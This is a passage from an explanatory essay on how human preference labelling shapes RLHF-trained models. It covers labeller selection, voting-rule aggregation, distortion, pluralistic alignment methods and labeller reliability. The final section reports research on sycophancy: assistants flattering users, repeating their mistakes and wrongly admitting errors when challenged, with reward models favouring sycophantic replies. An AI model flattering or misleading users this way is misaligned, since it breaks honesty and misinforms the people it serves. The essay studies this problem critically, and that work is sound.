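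By this measure, InstructGPT is a borderline case. Its rankings yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties, but the pairs from any one prompt overlap heavily. Pretraining also influenced the model in other ways, through the KL penalty and the pretraining text that PPO-ptx mixed into training. This may help explain why InstructGPT did about as badly as GPT-3 on the bias tests.

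One-word answers are very different from ordinary use, and labellers may still influence a model that has inherited values. PLURAL's results suggest that they do, because models moved towards whichever country the preference data represented.

ChatGPT used the word "delve" so often that readers came to treat it as a sign of machine-written text. A popular theory held that the word is common in Nigerian English and that African labellers had passed it on. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused in scientific abstracts. These words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and earlier scientific abstracts, so pretraining text probably isn't the source. But they weren't especially common in any national variety of English either, including Nigerian English, although the samples were small.

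Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared how two versions of a small Llama model continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the version with instruction and preference training used it 51 times per million. To see whether labellers could be responsible, the researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, from Global South countries where English is widely used. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one with more of the overused words. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of these words.

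Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their evidence is weaker than that. Their main test treats all the choices as independent, although each participant made about 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. The study had no comparison group from Europe or North America, so it couldn't show that the preference is specific to any region. They say that age, dialect or the habit of skimming unfamiliar text might explain the preference.

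However, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared matched base and instruction-tuned models and found no significant difference in how far their style departed from human writing. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, especially given an 80-fold increase in the use of "nuanced", but it is a reason not to attribute every verbal habit to preference training.

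Pretraining seems to supply many of a model's values and its ranking of dialects, while later training changes how strongly they show and adds new habits. The effect of who the labellers were is the hardest to measure. Doing so would require training the same base model on judgements from different groups of people who were given the same instructions.

### What are labellers for?

Whether the 40 contractors were the wrong people to hire depends on what their judgements were meant to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority. Evidence can concern either facts or a community's views, and which kind is needed affects who should be hired.

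| Role | What a labeller's judgement provides | Whom to hire | How to check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A prediction of what the designers would choose | People who agree with the designers | Compare it with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | Information about something that is true whatever people think | People with relevant expertise or experience | See whether labellers agree |
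| Evidence about a community's views | Information about what that community thinks | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Expect disagreement, and don't use designers' labels |
| Authority | A decision that the designers have reason to respect even if they disagree | A random, representative sample of the public | Expect disagreement, and don't use designers' labels |

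Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and hired people who agreed with them. If so, complaints that the labellers were unrepresentative are misplaced, since a company that wants to copy its own judgement has no reason to sample the public. But then the held-out tests also measured the wrong thing. They checked whether the reward model predicted the rankings of other contractors, when the natural check would be whether it predicts the researchers' rankings.

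The project didn't stick to one role for labellers, however. Asking candidates which cultural groups they could speak about treats them as a source of evidence, because the question makes sense only if they know something the researchers don't. Coyne also argues that an instruction to judge whether answers are helpful, truthful and harmless doesn't make clear whose standard applies. One labeller might guess at company policy while another follows their own conscience, and the reward model learns from both.

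Other teams have made different choices. When Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF in 2022, it mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them for agreement. Coyne reads this as gathering evidence. The clearest example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 proposal by Gordon and colleagues in which the developer of a classifier decides openly which groups' labels should count, and in what proportion. (How to combine labels that conflict is a problem of its own.)

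Coyne recommends different labellers for different questions. A company may reasonably decide for itself whether its chatbot sounds cheerful or neutral. People with medical knowledge should judge whether a dose of medicine is safe, and a sample of the community should judge whether a phrase is offensive. For political controversies, Coyne favours a representative panel whose decisions bind the company.

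The authority role is the most demanding. A lone contractor has no standing to decide how a chatbot should treat everyone else. Coyne thinks a panel could gain some standing if its members were a random or representative sample and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. Without that agreement, talk of representative labellers can do harm by letting a company appear to share responsibility for a model's behaviour while keeping control of it. The findings of Zhang and colleagues point to another problem, which is that a representative panel has little to decide if a model writes all the candidate answers and nearly all of them express the same values. The panel would therefore also need some say over which answers it compares.

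## What happens when labellers disagree?

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons; random choices would give 50%. The training data mostly don't show which comparisons they would have disagreed on because, to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons.

An agreement rate of 72.6% fits very different patterns. Labellers could split 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, or they could be unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%. The rate also doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in preference, because a tired labeller who clicks on the wrong answer lowers it just as much as one who wants something different from a chatbot.

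### How 60% becomes 98%

The reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is judging, so it can only treat disagreement as noise around that score. According to Coyne, this is reasonable if labellers are standing in for the designers. If their judgments are used as evidence of what a community thinks, averaging out the disagreement loses information.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this exactly with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the reward model correctly predicts that A wins 60% of the time. The trouble starts when the policy trains on that gap. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the ideal policy from the first section gives A with odds of

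$$e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, the policy copies the 60/40 split. With β = 0.1, users get A about 98% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal policy would give B about once in 640 million answers, although real training presumably stops far short of that. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of narrowing as preference collapse. It adds that many developers discard the split even earlier, by taking a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model.

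For a single question, giving nearly everyone the same answer isn't obviously wrong. If the model can't tell who is asking, always giving A suits 60% of people, while copying the 60/40 split suits only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). But the other 40% almost never get the answer they prefer, and if the same people are in the minority on many questions, the model will rarely suit them.

### Mild preferences and serious harms

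A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out.

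Suppose 80% of users are well off and the other 20% are low-income students. Reading about grants lowers each well-off user's welfare by 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 and raises each student's by 0.9. Including the information therefore raises average welfare by 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, answers that mention grants lose 80% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is then ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the ideal policy mentions grants about once in a million answers.

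Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target, and that a minority's judgements might deserve more weight when a text particularly affects that minority.

### Reward models as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. In the grant example it is the user's income. It could also be a labeller's mood, or which of two sets of instructions they were following. They proved that a reward model trained in the usual way combines judgements across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer from the set.

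The proof is short if we assume unlimited comparisons and let every answer have its own freely adjustable score. At the scores r that minimise the loss, the predicted average win rate of each answer y must equal its actual one:

$$E_z\left[P(y \succ z)\right] = E_z\left[\sigma\left(r(y) - r(z)\right)\right]$$

Here z is a randomly chosen competing answer. The left side is the Borda count and the right side rises with r(y), so answers with higher Borda counts get higher scores.

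Borda count is a respectable rule, but it is one of many, and they can disagree about the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 people:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
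| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C first, because it has the fewest first choices, and elects A. The ranked pairs method elects B. Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable. The winner may be a sensible compromise or, as Halpern and colleagues note, a bland answer that beats a more distinctive one.

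No voting rule avoids all such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that the group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B. Borda count violates this condition, which matters for language models because they often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose the 23 people also see a reworded copy of B, which each of them ranks just below B. With four answers, a first place is worth three points. B now wins by 47 points to C's 35, even though nobody has changed how they rank A, B and C. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine answers at a time, so near-copies could have shifted the scores in the same way.

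A real reward model can do worse than Borda count, because it has to score every answer with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. The proof shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. In their model, each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer, and prefers A to B with probability σ(c(u_A − u_B)), where c measures how consistently people choose the answer that is better for them. (The paper calls this β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average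 utility of the policy the method produces, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

Inconsistent choices help because they make win rates partly reflect how much people care. People who barely care choose almost at random, while people who care a lot choose reliably. In the grant example with c = 1, the grant information wins 53% of comparisons, and training gets the right result. With c = 20, the richer students choose fairly consistently even though their preference is slight, so the grant information wins only about 42%.

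If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

once there are enough possible answers. This is 1.08 for c = 1, about 2.5 for c = 5 and about 5 for c = 10. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority that gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets a tiny benefit from every answer except the special one. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits people 50/50. The special answer is the best on average, but the comparisons would look the same whichever answer was special, so no amount of data can identify it.

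RLHF doesn't reach this minimum. When c is large and the policy can move freely, its worst-case distortion is at least about c, or twice the minimum. With a limit on KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in c. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the policy can hardly ever give. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but misjudges the answers the policy has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting policy itself. The exponential result may not apply to InstructGPT, which was fairly close to that case because most of its comparisons were between answers from supervised models.

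An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does reach the minimum, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other allowed policy, and it doesn't use scores. For the 23 people above, and with no KL limit, it gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. But it can't restore information that the comparisons never contained. If 80% of users consistently vote against the grant information, Nash learning drops it too.

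### Using more of what labellers know

Some of the missing information is easy to collect. InstructGPT's labellers rated every answer from 1 to 7, which gives some idea of how strongly they felt, but the reward model was trained only on the order of the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares converges on average utility even with hidden context. That works only if a 6 means the same thing to different labellers, which is doubtful.

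Linking each person's comparisons would also help. With only one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person can distinguish these populations. InstructGPT's labellers made at least six comparisons at a time by ranking four or more answers, so this information was partly available.

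Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, with a wide distribution where people's judgements differ. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which labellers had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but they didn't include the criterion in the model's input. One version explained 89% of the variation in scores when trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data indicated that the model was missing information that affected the judgements.

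The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Another distributional model did worse, at 32.1%, when it ranked answers by their average score. The rate fell to 13.4% when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of each answer's distribution. It then correctly predicted which answer labellers found more helpful 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These figures describe only the reward models, because the researchers didn't train a chatbot with them. Ranking by the lowest scores also gives something close to a veto to whoever dislikes an answer most, which makes more sense for instructions on building a weapon than for political opinions.

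### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach is to train for whichever group the model currently serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first sort labellers into groups using only their choices. The algorithm assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to the labellers assigned to it, and repeats. At each training step, the policy then uses the reward model of the group that is doing worst.

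Their experiments show that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. With two equal groups, the model predicted one group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the other's with 70.4%. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, the model's accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. On one dataset, the minority's win rate against the starting model was 60.0% with MaxMin and 45.1% with a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one mixture. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of labellers for MaxMin, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which scored 52.0%. On two other datasets, the equivalent gains were only 2 and 3 points. GPT-4 was also used both to simulate the labellers and to judge the results on 50 test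 prompts, and real people don't divide so neatly into two groups.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted the idea to DPO by giving more weight to groups whose preferences the model fits badly. They report better results for the worst-served groups on a dataset of opinions from around the world, but warn that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance. The definition of a group matters a lot in both methods, because a tiny group with extreme preferences can steer the whole model.

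### Giving different people different answers

The 60/40 problem largely disappears if the model knows which answer each user prefers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that decides how often to give each answer based on the user's groups. The groups can overlap, so the same person might count as young, a nurse and a parent. The method needs only one comparison per person, and adding more groups hardly raises the number of people needed, although small groups still require a lot of data.

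They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which treats everyone alike. That means the group got about 93% of the welfare that the best fixed mix of coffees could have given it, up from 78%. When almost everyone in a group has the same favourite, the distortion approaches 1. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer about abortion or immigration. The PLURAL results in the previous section come closer to that problem.

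Personal reward models capture each user's preferences separately. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that share most of the model across users. A handful of choices from each user then sets a few numbers specific to them, such as how much weight to put on brevity or humour.

A simpler option is to put several views in the same reply. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule to pick, say, three winners and presenting them as typical answers to the question. In the 60/40 case, everyone would see the answer they prefer, but the reply would be longer. This doesn't help when the options exclude each other, as when people disagree about whether the model should answer at all.

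### Deciding the rules in public

People can also argue about general rules instead of voting on individual answers. In constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. Conitzer and colleagues quote its developers as saying they chose the first list in a "fairly ad-hoc way", and point to later work that drew on public input. Unlike any of the statistical methods, public discussion lets people persuade each other. A low-income student can explain why a chatbot should mention grants, and richer students with only a slight preference may well agree.

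But a list of principles doesn't remove the problem of combining views. Halpern and colleagues point out that writing the list already involves weighing conflicting preferences, and that someone still has to decide what happens when two principles clash.

Conitzer and colleagues also propose juries, in which several people rank the same answers and an openly chosen rule combines their rankings. With juries of five, the labelling effort behind InstructGPT's 33,207 reward-model prompts would have covered only about 6,600. Some rules are easier to game than others. Suppose two jurors rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the jury uses the average, the third juror can report 0 and lower the result from 5 to 4, closer to what they want. The median stays at 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't test whether juries or openly chosen rules lead to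 better models.

### Could personalisation make things worse?

A model that learns each user's preferences can also learn what that user likes to hear. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Conitzer and colleagues worry that separate AI systems might divide people unnecessarily and come into conflict with one another. Separate systems aren't always possible, for instance when a government needs one system for all its citizens. Ouyang and colleagues note that a model that serves one group can still affect everyone else.

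One reply is to limit personalisation. Brodkey and colleagues require every user's answers to stay within a fixed KL divergence of a common starting point. This limit is crude, however, because a model that is equally likely to confirm or correct a user's false belief can switch to always confirming it with a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

Limiting what a model personalises may work better, and would fit Coyne's advice to treat different kinds of question differently. Users could then choose an answer's tone and length but not its facts.

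Defenders of personalisation can also argue that a shared model isn't neutral. In the 60/40 example it gives nearly everyone the majority's answer, and a shared reward can also teach a model to flatter users, as a later section explains. It is still unclear whether shared or personalised models are riskier, because neither the coffee ratings nor GPT-4's simulated labellers can show whether a personalised model makes people more divided. This matters most in politics, where a single answer leaves many people dissatisfied but a personalised one could do the most harm.

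## How reliable are labellers' judgements?

The methods in the previous section combine people's choices, so they assume that each choice records something real, such as what a labeller prefers or which answer is better. But a labeller may have no preference between two polite greetings, or may miss a factual error because the answer sounds confident. InstructGPT's data can't show how often either happened, because most comparisons had only one labeller.

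### Random and systematic error

Occasional random errors by labellers weaken the feedback without reversing it. Suppose that 60% of labellers would prefer answer A after reading carefully, but that everyone clicks on the wrong answer one time in ten. A then wins 58% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32, but with enough comparisons the reward model will still learn that A is preferred.

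Errors that lean in one direction are worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe them with a simple formula. If labellers make a fraction f of their judgements under conditions that raise the chance of choosing A by δ, then A's observed share of wins is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where p₀ is its share without those conditions. Collecting more comparisons measures this shifted share more precisely, but doesn't remove the shift. If opinion is really split 50/50 and a fifth of judgements lean towards A by 15 percentage points, A wins 53% of the time. The reward gap is only 0.12, but the ideal policy multiplies A's odds by exp(0.12/β), which is about 3 for β = 0.1 and about 400 for InstructGPT's β of 0.02.

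Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that labellers who work under sustained strain, for instance from reading distressing material all day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Colleagues share these conditions, so their judgements could shift together.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no measurements. The numbers above are illustrations, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. The proposed pilot would look for unusually validating replies to distressed users at three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. But GPT-4o rated that model's newly generated comparisons, so even a clear result would reveal little about tired human labellers. A direct test would need records of what each labeller had been reading, which AI companies and their contractors don't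 publish.

There is better evidence that labellers share factual mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, using web searches if they wished. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so labellers must have made many of the same errors. At 25 ratings an hour, the extra votes also raised the work on each sentence from about 2 minutes to 13.

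### Do labellers have a preference to report?

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that many of the answers were close to random. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF data contain them too. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and from mistakes such as misreading the task.

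To detect non-attitudes, researchers need to ask the same person the same thing twice, but few preference datasets include such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms, which both contain near-repeats rated on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In a wider pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included.

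In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

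The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent and labelled them as they interpreted them, so the labels don't show how common non-attitudes are. Scores out of 100 can also drift in a way that direct choices between two answers can't, and InstructGPT's reward model was trained only on rankings.

PluriHarms also contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In a pair about reverse-engineering software, 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. In a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and one person scored the two versions 100 and 0. The software prompts averaged 48 and 49, so people's inconsistencies cancelled out, but the reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording had shifted the whole group. A reward model trained on plenty of data would reproduce only the second kind of inconsistency.

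When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent people, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They used a different measure of inconsistency here: for each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they compared how widely the person's ratings varied within the theme with how widely they varied across random sets of prompts. People in the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the other half. The paper doesn't explain how those counts relate to the 18.6%.

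This measure never compares two answers to the same question. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a person who carefully tells them apart may look inconsistent, while someone who gives 100 to anything that mentions a weapon looks perfectly consistent. The result shows that the choice of raters can change many verdicts, but not that the filtered verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a company couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

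### How confident wording hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the results. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers carefully themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

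| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20% and 25% is two or three answers. The cautious answers may also have had fewer errors because they were shorter. But the gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' figures is large for assertive answers and much smaller for cautious ones.

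Lack of time may be part of the explanation. The crowdworkers could look things up, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. First impressions probably mattered too. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated it as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

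Factual errors had little effect on overall scores, which are closer to what a reward model learns from, while refusing a reasonable request lowered them far more. Answers that people rated as more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness causes high scores, since good answers may simply sound more confident.

Preference data from other projects point the same way. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people's choices in RLHF datasets were biased against uncertain language. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes tests in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative rewards. They seem to penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis. (Labellers also tend to favour long answers and answers that agree with them, as later sections explain.)

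### Instructions and expectations

InstructGPT sometimes had the opposite fault and hedged too much, as in its answer about the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. That is plausible, especially if people otherwise dislike hedged answers, but it remains a guess because the team didn't train a second model on judgements made under different instructions. They thought that collecting prompts designed to expose the fault would greatly reduce it.

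Other studies show more directly that the task affects labellers' judgements. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images as well as text, improved instructions raised the rate of unanimous judgements about correctness from 61% to 75%. But labellers can agree more without judging better. For example, an instruction to reward humility could lead them all to reward needless hedging.

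Labellers' expectations of the system they are training can also affect their judgements. For example, a fast route along a cliff is the better choice only if the driver can stay on it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of videos.

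People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the first group would prefer more cautious driving than a randomly chosen person from the second about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the third, and the analysis used only 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The result also may not apply to chatbot answers, which are very different from driving videos.

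Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers the current model's typical behaviour, including its failures. They simulated training an agent to avoid cliffs. At three of four noise levels, training worked best when the simulated labeller had an accurate estimate of how erratically the agent moved.

### Are experts more reliable?

Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip comparisons for which they lacked the expertise. Hiring experts is the obvious alternative, but experts don't provide a single correct answer either. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two experts had each judged. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. (They could also call a tie, so this isn't directly comparable with InstructGPT's agreement rate.)

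Jha then looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet the ranking of the six models was the same whichever group's judgements Jha used. This was partly luck, because the models were fairly far apart. Jha estimates that in a ranking of ten models, switching groups would change the position of at least one model 86% of the time.

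Jha expects these differences to matter more for reward models, which learn from individual comparisons, but didn't train one. The concern may be overstated, since a reward model also learns patterns across many comparisons. Random differences between experts and crowdworkers should mostly cancel out. The differences will matter if experts consistently reward something that crowdworkers miss, such as accuracy in a confident answer.

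Experts and crowds agree more when the task is clearly defined. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 German TikTok comments for hate speech and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Agreement is harder to reach in mental health. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who judged the safety of chatbot answers disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores can't resolve that. Experts are also expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* paid its experts $250 an hour, more than ten times what Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers earned.

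### What helps, and what does it cost?

The cheapest check is to show labellers some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. This identifies labellers who answer at random, but not those who always fall for confident wording, because their mistakes are consistent.

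Better information can help with those. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and took the most common verdict from up to 50 attempts at each sentence. It was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the majority of human raters, as judged against answers from other, more careful human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its attempts agreed least, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences, 15% of the set, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

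Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when people also saw the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found. That implies they were right about 85% of the time on the difficult sentences. Seeing the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made people rely on it too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate. Checking one sentence is much simpler than ranking several long answers, so the gains might not carry over to InstructGPT's labellers.

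AI critiques have had mixed results. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out mistakes in other models' answers, did better than individual people. But Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone.

Replacing labellers with AI judges saves money but introduces other errors. Jha tested three open models on MultiPref and found that they changed their preferred answer in 24–45% of comparisons when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. Running every comparison in both orders reveals this problem but doubles the computation. When the order didn't change their choice, all three models agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

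## Why do models trained on approval flatter and mislead?

A model trained on labellers' approval can learn to produce whatever they approve of, including errors they miss. One result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user against the facts or sound judgement. Another is wrong answers that are harder to spot.

### What labellers and reward models favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's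 right. Are you sure?"

To find out whether labellers had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted labellers' choices for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

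The team then collected 266 misconceptions and had Claude 2's reward model score different replies to a user who believed them. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the plain corrections gave no explanation. Sycophantic replies usually lost to corrections that explained the mistake, but they still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true. The reward model may simply have been wrong about some of these.

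Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't the users in these conversations, so persuasive writing probably influenced their choices more than the pleasure of being agreed with did.

Agreement isn't always a fault, of course, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The researchers then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people chose the less agreeable answer from the share in which they chose the more agreeable one. These are the differences in percentage points:

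| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

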